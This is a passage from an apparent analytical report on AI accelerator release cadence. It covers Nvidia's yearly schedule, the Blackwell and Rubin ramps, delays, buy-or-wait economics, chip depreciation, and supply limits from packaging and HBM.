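AMD has followed a similar pattern. It released new architectures for its Instinct accelerators in 2020, 2021, 2023 and 2025, and released variants in between. Its 2024 chip, the MI325X, has the same architecture as the MI300X of 2023 but 256 gigabytes of memory instead of 192. In *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025) counted four new AMD data center GPUs in two years.

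Google released two versions of its fifth-generation TPU in 2023, one for low cost and one for high performance. The sixth generation followed in 2024 and the seventh in 2025, so Google has also released a new generation roughly every year. Amazon was slower at first. It launched Trainium in 2022 and Trainium2 in late 2024, but Trainium3 came only a year later.

AMD has caught up with Nvidia on some measures. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that Nvidia's best GPU of 2017 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's in 16-bit arithmetic, but that AMD's best of 2025 was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's. Nvidia still led in 4-bit arithmetic, which it chose to improve in Blackwell Ultra. The researchers don't think AMD's gains are large enough to threaten Nvidia's position, partly because Nvidia's software is more widely used and better supported.

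### Why Nvidia sped up

Competition is the most common explanation for the shorter interval. Techgoondu, a technology news site, described the yearly schedule as a way to stay ahead of rivals and noted that Huang presented it in Taipei while the heads of AMD, Intel and Qualcomm were there to announce their own chips. Later that month, Fortune (2024) reported that Huang expected Blackwell to hold off competitors. Nvidia had good reason to worry about AMD's progress and the custom chips of its own largest customers. The evidence for this motive is circumstantial, though, since most of it is journalists' interpretation of the timing.

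Nvidia itself emphasizes demand in explaining the shorter interval. When it announced the one-year schedule, its quarterly data center revenue had just grown more than fivefold in a year, to $22.6 billion. That money could pay for more engineers to work on several generations at once, and Nvidia's research and development budget rose from $5.3 billion in 2022 to $8.7 billion in 2024. But strong demand also reduces the pressure to hurry, because a company that can sell every chip it makes loses few sales by keeping the old model for another year. Limited wafer supply does give Nvidia a reason to make faster chips, because it can sell them at higher prices and earn more from each wafer.

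The slowdown in manufacturing progress helps explain how Nvidia could move to yearly releases. When most of the gain came from smaller transistors, a chip designer had little new to offer until TSMC had a new process ready. Number formats, memory and packaging can improve between processes. Blackwell Ultra used the same process as Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra will mainly combine more of the dies used in Rubin.

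These explanations suggest that competition gave Nvidia a reason to release chips more often, high revenue let it fund the faster schedule, and new sources of improvement gave it something to sell every year. No public evidence shows how Nvidia's managers weighed these factors.

### Do yearly releases strain suppliers?

In *Is NVIDIA Leading Itself Into An AI Supply Chain Exhaustion?* (2025), Zuhair reported a warning from the analyst Dan Nystedt that Nvidia's release pace might exhaust its supply chain. A design flaw had reduced the share of working Blackwell chips, and server makers were just getting production going in early 2025. Nvidia then announced Blackwell Ultra for the second half of that year, which left server makers only about six months to earn money from one product before preparing for the next.

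Zuhair also expected Rubin as early as the end of 2025 or the start of 2026, which proved wrong. Suppliers had about a year between Blackwell Ultra and Rubin. Refreshes are also easier for suppliers than new architectures because much of the design stays the same. Even Rubin, a new architecture, kept the 72-GPU layout of the Blackwell cabinet, and Nvidia says Rubin's cable-free trays make assembly up to 18 times faster. Rubin Ultra reuses Rubin's dies but could be harder for server makers because it needs a completely new cabinet.

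The number of chips Nvidia wants also strains suppliers, and would at any release schedule. In November 2026 Nvidia announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics to expand production of substrates, the base layers on which chip packages sit. Such agreements give suppliers more confidence to build new capacity, but a yearly schedule still adds the risk that equipment or parts made for one generation will lose their value when the next one arrives.

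## How long a new chip takes to produce a new AI model

Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024. In February 2026, 23 months later, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model trained and served entirely on Blackwell racks. By then Nvidia was selling Blackwell Ultra and had launched Rubin. New chips now launch every year, but it takes closer to two years after a chip's launch to release a model made with it.

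### From launch to release

The route has several stages, each with a fairly typical length:

| Stage | Typical duration |
|---|---|
| Launch event to first volume shipments | 7–9 months |
| Nvidia's sale to a working chip | 6 weeks to 6 months, most often about 3 months |
| Debugging a new kind of system | Weeks, but more than half a year for the first Blackwell cabinets |
| Final training run | Roughly 1–3 months |
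| Further training and testing before release | Weeks to several months |

The stages overlap, because a cloud company can install one batch of cabinets while Nvidia builds the next, and a developer can run experiments on the first few thousand chips long before it has enough for a big training run.

The estimate for the second stage comes from Epoch AI, which used it to work out which chips OpenAI had. Installation takes up part of this time and has become much faster. CoreWeave, a neocloud, disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware began earning money about three months after delivery. By late 2025 it had cut the delay to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI.

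Ordinary buyers are slower. Futurum Group (2026) surveyed 824 people who make decisions about data center chips. Of those buying computing hardware, 62% needed at least four months to get from purchase to a new cluster's first output, nearly a quarter needed six months or more, and only 6% needed less than two. These times include the wait for delivery, so they aren't directly comparable with CoreWeave's.

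Building a data center takes longer than anything in the table. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, but constructing a building for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years. Epoch AI assumes another 150 days between finishing the roof and starting operations. A cloud company that wants a large site ready when a new chip ships therefore has to start building before Nvidia launches the chip and guess how much power and cooling the chip will need.

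It is hard for outsiders to tell when engineers start and finish debugging a new cluster. Large clusters break down often even when the hardware is mature. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 H100s in 2024 and recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Engineers learn over time which parts fail and how to restart quickly, and they have to learn some of this again for each new kind of system.

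The last stage, between the end of training and release, varies most. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and refining it before releasing it in March 2023. Developers now release models every few months, so most can't be spending that long on this stage.

### Blackwell's two years

In May 2024 Huang told investors Blackwell production would ramp up in the quarter ending that October and customers would have data centers running the quarter after. Nvidia then found the design flaw that left too few usable chips, and fixed it by changing a mask, one of the templates used to print the circuits. Volume shipments began in the last quarter of 2024, about one quarter late.

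The cabinets that hold the chips caused a longer delay than the chips themselves. Nvidia's main Blackwell product was the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet that links 72 Blackwell GPUs and 36 Nvidia Grace processors. Based on Epoch AI's figures for power per GPU, an eight-GPU H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts and a GB200 cabinet about 130. That much heat in one cabinet requires liquid cooling, which many data centers didn't have. In late 2024 The Information reported that cabinets were overheating and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to change the design several times. Server makers also struggled with leaks, software bugs and faulty connections between chips. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that they had largely solved these problems.

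CoreWeave began renting out GB200 cabinets in February 2025, but training a frontier model on hundreds of them is much harder than renting one. In August 2025, at least eight months after volume shipments began, SemiAnalysis reported that nobody had yet completed a large training run on them, because the software was immature and the hardware was still unreliable.

Old chips also remained a large part of developers' fleets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about three Hopper GPUs for every two Blackwells at the end of 2025. Each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100 equivalents, so the Blackwells supplied about 63% of the computing power.

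OpenAI's models followed the same transition. An NVIDIA blog post describes GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, as trained and deployed on systems that included both Hopper and GB200. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in February 2026, trained and deployed entirely on GB200. "Entirely" may be slightly overstated, because the post describes the newer model as combining the abilities of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. If OpenAI made it by training one of those models further, some of the work behind it took place on Hopper.

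These dates show how long the transition took at one company, and they come from a supplier with an interest in promoting its product. Another developer may have trained a model on Blackwell earlier without saying so. Blackwell also affected AI progress before any model was trained entirely on it, since OpenAI could run experiments and serve customers on the chips as soon as they worked.

Once the cabinets were reliable, they sped up training by more than the chip's arithmetic speed would suggest. In MLPerf, an industry benchmark, GB200 cabinets trained the largest test model three times as fast as Hopper, according to NVIDIA, and gave nearly twice the performance per dollar. The chip's peak 8-bit and 16-bit speeds are only 2.5 times Hopper's. At three times the speed, a 90-day run would take 30 days on the same number of GPUs. Blackwell Ultra was more than four times as fast as Hopper. Its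 8-bit and 16-bit speeds match Blackwell's, so the extra gain must come from 4-bit arithmetic, memory or better software.

By the time GPT-5.3-Codex was released, however, GB200 was no longer Nvidia's main product. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, published a month earlier, found that Blackwell Ultra already accounted for most of the computing power Nvidia was selling.

### Did linked cabinets make larger models practical?

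Blackwell's cabinets may have mattered more for the size of models than for the speed of training them. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, have to be in GPU memory before it can answer. Each conversation also takes up memory, because the GPUs store intermediate results for all the text so far (the "KV cache"). They produce an answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and serving many conversations together is much cheaper than serving them one by one. But the system can only do so if it has enough memory left after loading the weights.

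Hopper servers linked only eight GPUs with fast connections. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters stored in 8 bits each, so its weights take up 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and each long conversation needs another 10 GB. Eight H100s have 640 GB in total, which is too little for the weights. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB, which leaves room for 12 conversations. A GB200 cabinet has about 13,800 GB, which leaves room for more than a thousand conversations.

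The table compares 72 GPUs in different arrangements, with a smaller model for contrast. It assumes that each separate server needs its own copy of the model.

| 72 GPUs, arranged as | Conversations at once, 100 billion parameters | Conversations at once, 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nine separate H200 servers | 918 | 108 |
| One linked group of H200s (hypothetical) | 1,005 | 915 |
| One GB200 cabinet | 1,372 | 1,282 |

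Moving from the small model to the large one cuts the number of conversations by nearly 90% on separate servers, but by only 7% in the cabinet. Most of this difference comes from the links rather than Blackwell's larger memory, since 72 linked H200s would do almost as well. The large model still needs more arithmetic for each token, but the cabinet removes most of the other disadvantages of its size.

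The history of GPT-4.5 fits this account. OpenAI released it in February 2025, when most AI computing still ran on Hopper chips, and described it as the company's largest model yet. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o, and stopped offering the model to software developers that July. But OpenAI never disclosed the model's size, and a general shortage of GPUs could also explain the price.

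DeepSeek's experience is evidence against the stronger claim that large models needed the new cabinets. The Chinese developer served its 671-billion-parameter models on H800s, despite their slower links. It spread each copy over 18 servers with a total of 144 GPUs, so no server had to hold the whole model. By DeepSeek's own calculation, its theoretical revenue at list prices was more than six times the cost of renting the GPUs. So the table's assumption of one copy per server is too pessimistic for a developer with excellent engineers. DeepSeek had also designed its models to be served this way, with a compact KV cache and only 37 billion parameters active for each token.

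Google has long linked its TPUs in groups of hundreds or thousands, so it never faced Hopper's eight-GPU limit. If that limit was severe, Google should have been able to serve larger models earlier than developers who relied on Nvidia. Nobody outside the company can check this, because Google doesn't publish the sizes of its Gemini models.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the claim. Large models were possible on Hopper, but they were expensive or required unusual engineering. Linked cabinets made these models cheaper and easier to serve, especially in long conversations. Rubin is unlikely to bring a similar jump because its cabinets also link 72 GPUs and have about as much memory as Blackwell Ultra's. Its main gains are in speed and cost.

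### Rubin so far

Nvidia launched Rubin in January 2026 and said it was already in "full production", with systems due from its partners in the second half of the year. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*, Nvidia began ramping up component production in the spring and shipped the first cabinets for revenue in August, about seven months after it had claimed full production. (Vera is the processor paired with Rubin GPUs, as Grace is with Blackwell.)

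In June, server suppliers dismissed some observers' doubts that Rubin would arrive on time. They told Lee (2026), in *Supply chain dismisses Vera Rubin doubts, sees ramp from 3Q26*, that business would pick up from the third quarter. They were right, as Rubin cabinets were running by mid-November at Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026).

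| | Blackwell | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | March 2024 | January 2026 |
| First volume shipments | Last quarter of 2024 | August 2026 |
| Revenue in first large quarter | $11 billion | $20 billion |
| Share of Nvidia's data center revenue that quarter | 31% | 19% |
| Time for hyperscalers to bring cabinets into production | About two months | About one month |

Nvidia calls Rubin the fastest product ramp in its history. That is true in dollars, but Blackwell made up a larger share of Nvidia's sales in its own first large quarter, which ended in January 2025. Blackwood notes that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for Rubin, so the ramps can't be compared by number of chips.

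The faster installation matters more for AI developers. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that hyperscalers brought Rubin into production in about half the time Grace Blackwell took. That is plausible, because the cooling, the data centers and the 72-GPU layout already existed. But the comparison covers the first cabinets at the most capable customers, and much work remains between bringing a cabinet into production and training a frontier model on thousands of them.

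If Rubin followed Blackwell's timetable, a model trained and served entirely on it would appear 14 to 16 months after volume shipments began, between October and December 2027. Rubin could well be quicker, since engineers have solved the problems with a new type of cabinet that caused much of Blackwell's delay. Saving a few months would move the date to the middle of 2027.

Volume has been a bigger problem than the launch date. In November 2026 the bank Nomura cut its forecast of Rubin GPUs for 2026 from 2.02 million to 1.63 million, according to EconoTimes' *Nomura Shifts Nvidia Rubin Deliveries to 2027 as SpaceX Plans Compute Expansion* (2026). Nomura blamed shortages of working HBM4 memory and advanced packaging, along with the difficulty of cooling denser systems. It also cut its 2026 forecast for NVL72 cabinets from 62,000 to 60,000. It expects some of the late cabinets in early 2027,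 and raised its forecast for that year from 66,000 to 75,000.

Nomura cut its forecast for Rubin GPUs by 19% but its cabinet forecast by only 3%, probably because the cabinet forecast also includes Blackwell. The 60,000 cabinets it forecasts would hold 4.3 million GPUs, far more than the 1.63 million Rubins. The 390,000 Rubins cut from the forecast would have filled about 5,400 cabinets, but the cabinet forecast fell by only 2,000. If Nomura counts GPUs and cabinets on the same schedule, it must expect extra Blackwell cabinets to replace more than half of the lost Rubin cabinets.

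Nvidia also lowered Rubin's listed memory and link speeds after the launch. Lower memory speeds would let Nvidia use HBM4 stacks that fall short of the original target, which would fit Nomura's account of poor yields. That account wouldn't explain the slower links, however. A supplier can keep to its schedule by shipping a somewhat weaker product, which a comparison of launch dates misses.

Kyber, Nvidia's new cabinet for 144 Rubin Ultra GPUs, is rumored to have slipped from 2027 to 2028. Nvidia denied the rumor in July 2026 and said its roadmap was intact, but Shilov points out that Huang didn't address Kyber when he promised "giant amounts" of Rubin. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) cites supply chain sources in Taiwan who said a delay was unlikely to change Nvidia's chip roadmap.

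The rumor and the denial are easier to reconcile if the roadmap refers to chips rather than cabinets. Nvidia could release Rubin Ultra in 2027 in a cabinet like today's and add Kyber later. Developers would then get the faster chip on time but wait for the larger group of linked GPUs. That delay would matter less than a late Blackwell cabinet in 2025, because 72 linked GPUs already hold a trillion-parameter model with plenty of room.

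### What a six-month delay costs

A late chip doesn't stop the growth of AI computing power, because the supplier can usually keep selling the old one. Suppose the world's compute stock is 5 units, and the supplier's factories can make enough old chips to add 1 unit each quarter. A new chip is 2.5 times as fast, like Blackwell compared with the H100. If it arrives on time, the year's production adds:

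4 quarters × 2.5 = 10

If the new chip is two quarters late and the old chip takes its place on the production line, the year adds:

(2 quarters × 1) + (2 quarters × 2.5) = 7

The stock ends the year at 12 instead of 15, which is 20% less. On schedule, it would have tripled over the year. At that rate of growth, the time it takes to go from 12 to 15 is:

12 months × ln(15 ÷ 12) ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.4 months

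So a six-month delay to the chip costs about 2.4 months of growth in the stock. The calculation assumes that the supplier switches all production at once, that every chip starts work immediately, and that nobody retires old chips. It also assumes that buyers want the old chip just as much and that the factories make the same number of either chip. The last of these assumptions matters most:

| What happens during the two late quarters | Added in the year | Stock at year's end | Growth lost |
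|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 15 | None |
| Factories make two old chips in place of each new one | 9 | 14 | 0.8 months |
| Factories make one old chip in place of each new one | 7 | 12 | 2.4 months |
| Factories make nothing | 5 | 10 | 4.4 months |

A Blackwell has two large dies and a Hopper has one, so a supplier with a fixed number of wafers could make up to twice as many Hoppers as Blackwells. A full doubling is unlikely because the supplier would also need enough memory and packaging for the extra chips. If parts suppliers have already switched their lines to parts that fit only the new generation, some capacity will stand idle.

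The loss shrinks over time if the next generation arrives on schedule. Suppose that without the delay, the stock would have tripled again the next year, from 15 to 45. If the supplier still adds those 30 units, the delayed stock reaches 42, which is about three weeks of growth behind. But if every later chip also slips by two quarters, the supplier never catches up.

A six-month delay can set back an individual developer much more than the world as a whole. A developer whose new data center can only take the new cabinets loses all six months of that site's output while it waits for them. It could try to rent older chips, but it would need three Hoppers to match the training speed of one Blackwell, based on the MLPerf results.

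Rubin's shortfall in 2026 looks modest by this measure. The 390,000 GPUs that Nomura cut from its forecast would have added 3.4 million H100e, at about 8.8 H100e each. If Nvidia sold the same number of Blackwells instead, the loss would fall to about 2.5 million. The world's stock would reach about 54 million H100e at the end of 2026 if additions kept growing 2.5-fold a year. The shortfall is 5% to 6% of that total, or roughly two to four weeks of growth.

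## How frequent releases change what buyers do

Buyers can also slow the growth of AI computing power by putting off purchases until a better chip arrives. On Nvidia's yearly schedule, the wait is at most about a year. Whether a buyer gains by waiting depends on how much a chip bought now would earn in the meantime.

### Buying now or waiting

Suppose a cloud company can buy a chip today, or wait a year and buy the same amount of computing power for less. Buying now pays if:

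R − O > P × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g))

Here R is the yearly revenue from renting out the chip, O is the yearly cost of running it, P is its price, and g is the yearly gain in performance per dollar. The left side is the income the company gives up by waiting, and the right side is the money it saves.

Epoch AI estimates g at about 30%. A new H100 cost roughly $31,000 in August 2026, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs, so waiting a year saves about $7,200. Running costs vary, but $1 an hour is a reasonable assumption. About 20 cents of that pays for electricity (2 kilowatts at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour), and the rest covers space, staff and repairs.

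For R, *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) gives the price of one-year H100 contracts in October 2025 and March 2026. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports a later figure from Ornn, which tracks rental prices.

| H100 rent per hour | Yearly revenue | Revenue minus running costs | Saved by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.70 (contract, October 2025) | $14,900 | $6,100 | $7,200 | Wait |
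| $2.35 (contract, March 2026) | $20,600 | $11,800 | $7,200 | Buy |
| $3.28 (hourly rental, September 2026) | $28,700 | $20,000 | $7,200 | Buy |

The break-even rent is about $1.82 an hour. The October result is close, and buying would have paid even then at $25,000, the lower of two prices that IntuitionLabs found. But the price of a card excludes the server and network. If those bring the cost to $50,000 per GPU, waiting saves $11,500, and buying in March only just pays. The formula also omits an advantage of waiting, because the later chip is a year newer and should keep earning for longer.

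Whether it makes sense to wait for a newer chip depends as much on the length of the rental contract as on the chip. In October 2026 Huang said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build and earns $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that this revenue matches what CoreWeave gets on contracts of three to six months. Five-year contracts pay only $9.7 million to $18.7 million a year per megawatt, against a building cost of $50 million. Waiting a year would save at most $11.5 million per megawatt, and probably less, because buildings and power equipment don't get cheaper the way computing does. So the lowest-paying five-year contract earns less in a year than waiting could save, even before running costs. A builder might still sign it, because the same customer may not be there a year later.

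Yearly releases can give buyers less reason to wait. Suppose performance per dollar improves by an average of 30% a year, but new chips come out only every two years, so it jumps by 69% at each launch and doesn't change in between. A buyer one year before a launch would save $12,700 by waiting, more than the $11,800 an H100 would earn in that year at March 2026 rents. With yearly releases, waiting a year would save only $7,200, so the same buyer would never wait.

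In CRN Asia's *How Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro are adapting to Nvidia's fast AI Chip* (2025), Neil Anderson of World Wide Technology, which helps companies buy and install computers, said that customers can't wait for the next chip because there is always another. An Nvidia director said that CEO Jensen Huang encourages customers to buy some chips each year instead of all they can at once.

### How scarcity removes the reason to wait

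H100 rents rose as the cheaper-to-run Blackwells arrived, though before late 2025 most people in the industry had expected them to fall. By March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

Scarcity raises R, and it can also reduce g, since suppliers can charge more for the new chips. In early 2026, server makers raised their prices by much more than their component costs had risen. If a server's price rises as fast as its performance, g is zero and waiting saves nothing. A buyer who waits may also find that other customers have already reserved next year's chips. However, SemiAnalysis reports that high prices led some operators to slow or abandon their plans.

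The market loosened in November 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic handed back some of the chips it was renting and that SpaceX cut its hourly rent for Blackwells from $15.50 to about $11. Even the reduced rent was well above the $6.75 that Ornn's index showed for the B200 in September. H100 rents would have to fall about 45% from their September level before waiting was worthwhile in the example above.

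### How long developers train frontier models on a chip

Epoch AI has measured the "frontier lifespan" of AI chips, meaning the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. A model counts as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The data cover 149 such models and 14 chip designs.

Epoch AI left out any design with a frontier model in the previous seven months, because developers might use it again. It chose seven months because 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same recent chip were shorter than that. Twelve designs remained:

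| Chip designs | Number | Median frontier lifespan | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 (2017) and newer | 5 | 3.9 years | 2.3–4.5 years |
| Older than the V100 | 7 | 2.6 years | 0.6–3.7 years |

A recent chip stayed in frontier use for nearly four years, long enough for several newer products to appear. Consistent with this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 partly on Hopper chips and released it in December 2025, three and a quarter years after the H100 came out in September 2022.

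The 3.9-year figure is uncertain because it rests on only five designs. It excludes chips still in use, some of which may turn out to last longest, and this biases the median downward. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which creates a smaller upward bias. Epoch AI also couldn't determine which chips trained nine of the frontier models. Chips from the yearly schedule are too new to have complete lifespans, so the study can't show whether faster releases shorten them.

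Chips no longer used for frontier training usually do other work for years. SiliconANGLE expects them to run inference in their third and fourth years, then jobs such as fine-tuning and internal data processing from the fifth. The chips rarely break. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from a university supercomputer whose operators replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s per year. Meta had 419 interruptions in 54 days, but most such faults need only a restart. Google and Microsoft retired three older Nvidia chip models from their clouds seven to nine years after launch, but not because the chips had stopped working.

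### Do chips lose their value in three years or six?

Companies spread the cost of a chip over its expected useful life, an accounting practice called depreciation. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which costs $10,000 a year over four years but $5,000 a year over eight. Assuming a longer life makes profits look higher, though the company has paid the same amount.

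Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet depreciate their chips over six years. Amazon has cut its period from six years to five because AI technology is changing so fast (李, *AI支出热潮是否正在埋下“贬值定时炸弹”？*). The investor Michael Burry argues that the chips will be obsolete in two or three years (Blockworks, *The useful lives of machines*). He estimates that big technology companies will understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, buyers have to earn back the cost of a chip about twice as fast as they assume in their accounts, and lenders who accept chips as security are taking more risk than they think.

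Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, by Mihir Kshirsagar, explains how a working chip could become worthless. In a data center with limited power, old chips use electricity that new ones could use, so once new chips earn several times as much per kilowatt, the owner earns more by replacing the old ones. Kshirsagar also doubts that there are enough buyers for the used chips that yearly releases will put on the market. In December 2025 an H100 rented for $2.10 an hour, down from a peak of over $8, and an A100 for $1.35. He inferred from these prices that owners were barely covering their running costs, and predicted that H100s would become uneconomical in power-limited data centers once Blackwell was widely available.

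Rental prices since then are a good test of that prediction. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* tracks A100 rental prices, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 cloud providers post for whole groups of chips.

| Chips | Period | Change in rent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one-year contracts | October 2025 to March 2026 | +38% | SemiAnalysis |
| H100, hourly rental | August to September 2026 | +22% | 정 |
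| A100, hourly rental | March to September 2026 | +20% | Ornn |
| Chips from 2020–2023, posted median | October 2024 to November 2026 | +19% | Sarı |
| Chips from before 2020, posted median | October 2024 to November 2026 | −40% | Sarı |

So far the prediction has failed. The H100 was four years old in September 2026, and its rental price was rising. Customers were renting 90% of the A100s on offer, up from 74% in March, even though the number on offer had grown by 13%. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has A100 contracts running into 2029. Huang was also wrong when he said in March 2025 that once Blackwell shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away." By September 2026 he was calling Nvidia's hardware a durable asset in high rental demand. Both statements are weak evidence, because he was selling new chips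 in 2025 and answering worries about depreciation in 2026.

The investor Tunguz interprets the widening gap between B200 and H200 rents, from $0.28 in November 2025 to $1.80 in 2026, as a sign of depreciation. A wider gap shows that the newer chip's rent rose relative to the older chip's, but the older chip's rent can still rise, as the H100's did.

Old chips can compete with new ones because their rents adjust. An A100 is much slower than an H100 but rents for much less. Ornn calculates that, at September 2026 rents and full use, an A100 produced a million tokens from the open model gpt-oss-120b for $0.12, compared with $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. The A100 and H100 figures come from different software setups, so the exact ratio between them is doubtful. On an older model that uses all its parameters for every token, the A100 and H100 cost about the same per token and the B200 was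 much cheaper.

Better software helps old chips as well as new ones, as the research firm Alpine Macro argued in reply to Burry. At Microsoft, for example, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues grouped users' requests by length so that long ones no longer held up short ones. This roughly halved the number of GPUs needed for the same work (*Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, 2026).

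The 2026 rents still don't prove that six years is right, because they reflect a shortage. Ornn estimates that in the fourth and fifth years from now, an H100 will rent for 47% of its current price and a B200 for 31%. Both chips would still be earning money by then, though the H100 would be about nine years old.

Another way to value an old chip is by what the same computing power would cost new. This table compares that replacement cost with the chip's value in a company's accounts, both as a share of the original price. The 41% rate is the long-run trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured.

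| Chip's age | Replacement cost, g = 30% | Replacement cost, g = 41% | Book value, six-year life | Book value, five-year life | Book value, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 77% | 71% | 83% | 80% | 67% |
| 2 years | 59% | 50% | 67% | 60% | 33% |
| 3 years | 46% | 36% | 50% | 40% | 0% |
| 5 years | 27% | 18% | 17% | 0% | 0% |

Depreciating chips over three years writes them off far too quickly, while using six years values them somewhat too highly at first. Replacement cost also overstates the value of old chips, which use more power and have fewer years left. Amazon's five years looks like the best of the three, though Zeoli's point that chips earn most of their money early would justify larger charges in the first years. In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) likewise doesn't find the companies' estimates unreasonable. He is more concerned that American accounting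 rules don't require companies to depreciate the parts of a large asset separately.

### Unsold servers and unsuitable buildings

Server makers have less time than cloud companies to recover from a badly timed purchase. During the H100 shortage, Lenovo sometimes had to wait more than 50 weeks for chips, so it built up stock in anticipation of future demand. Such stock can be hard to sell when a new generation arrives. In early 2025, Hewlett Packard Enterprise blamed lower server profits partly on excess inventory from the quick switch from Hopper to Blackwell.

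Dell and Lenovo began ordering more cautiously, and Dell now asks customers to say well in advance what they will need. Leftover servers usually sell eventually, but their chips sit idle until then.

Buildings are harder to adjust because at least one new product is likely to arrive during the one to two years of construction. A hall with 12 megawatts for its computers could power 300 cabinets of 40 kilowatts each, enough for four H100 servers per cabinet. It could power 100 GB200 cabinets, which draw 120 kilowatts each according to CRN Asia, but only if the owner installed liquid cooling and much heavier wiring. A later cabinet in the Rubin family is due to draw 600 kilowatts, so the hall could power only 20.

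Owners of older data centers therefore often keep older chips or buy new ones in smaller servers. Tom's Hardware cites these buildings as one reason the A100 remains profitable. Nvidia tries to prevent the mismatch between chips and buildings by publishing its roadmap years ahead and working with Schneider Electric and Vertiv, which make power and cooling equipment, on the designs its future cabinets will need.

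### Growth or replacement?

If yearly releases made buyers throw out their old chips, part of each new generation would only replace the one before. If every chip retires at the same age, the share of new computing power that goes to replacement is:

replacement share = 1 ÷ (yearly growth factor of additions)^(life in years)

| Life of a chip | Additions grow 2.5-fold a year | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
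|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 16% | 44% | 69% |
| 3 years | 6% | 30% | 58% |
| 6 years | Under 1% | 9% | 33% |

At the compute stock's recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, replacing old chips takes only a small share of new capacity, even if Burry is right that chips last two years. For now, faster releases therefore speed up the stock's growth to the extent that they bring better chips sooner. If growth fell to 1.2-fold a year, replacing chips after three years would take more than half of all new capacity.

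Replacing old chips already matters where power is short. Thirteen H100 servers hold 104 GPUs and draw about 130 kilowatts. A GB200 cabinet draws about the same power and counts as 180 H100s. An owner with no spare power who replaces the servers with the cabinet gains only 76 H100 equivalents, because 58% of the cabinet's capacity makes up for the chips removed. That 58% is lost worldwide only if nobody else has the power and space to run the old servers.

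## How shortages of packaging and memory limit chip output

The number of chips Nvidia can allocate depends on parts and factory time it buys from other companies. In August 2026, customers' forecasts implied that its revenue would double in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. But on NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), chief financial officer Colette Kress told investors to expect growth of about 70%, because supply wouldn't allow more. By December 1 she expected about 75%, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). That would leave revenue about an eighth below what the forecasts implied. The real shortfall may be smaller, since customers who expect to get only part of an order have a reason to ask for more than they need.

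### The scarcest input sets the limit

A supplier's output is the smallest of three numbers, which depend on its supplies of logic dies, packaging and HBM:

logic limit = logic wafers × chips' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

packaging limit = packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

memory limit = (gigabytes of HBM ÷ gigabytes per chip) × packaging yield

Yield is the share of units that work. Epoch AI uses these formulas in reverse to calculate how many wafers and how much memory a given number of chips needs. Packaging yield appears in all three because the dies and memory in a failed package are lost.

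Suppose a supplier makes a GPU with two large dies and 288 gigabytes (GB) of HBM. Die yield is 70% and packaging yield is 90%. For the next quarter it has secured:

| Input | Amount secured | Calculation | GPUs this allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 60,000 wafers, with dies for 30 GPUs each | 60,000 × 30 × 0.7 × 0.9 | 1,134,000 |
| Packaging | 80,000 wafers, with 15 packages each | 80,000 × 15 × 0.9 | 1,080,000 |
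| HBM | 288 million GB | 1,000,000 × 0.9 | 900,000 |

The supplier can make 900,000 GPUs. If TSMC offers it 20% more logic wafers, it can still make only 900,000, and the extra dies sit in storage. With 20% more memory instead, it could make 1,080,000, and packaging would then limit output too. Raising the packaging yield from 90% to 95% would allow 950,000 GPUs from the same parts, but a better die yield would add none.

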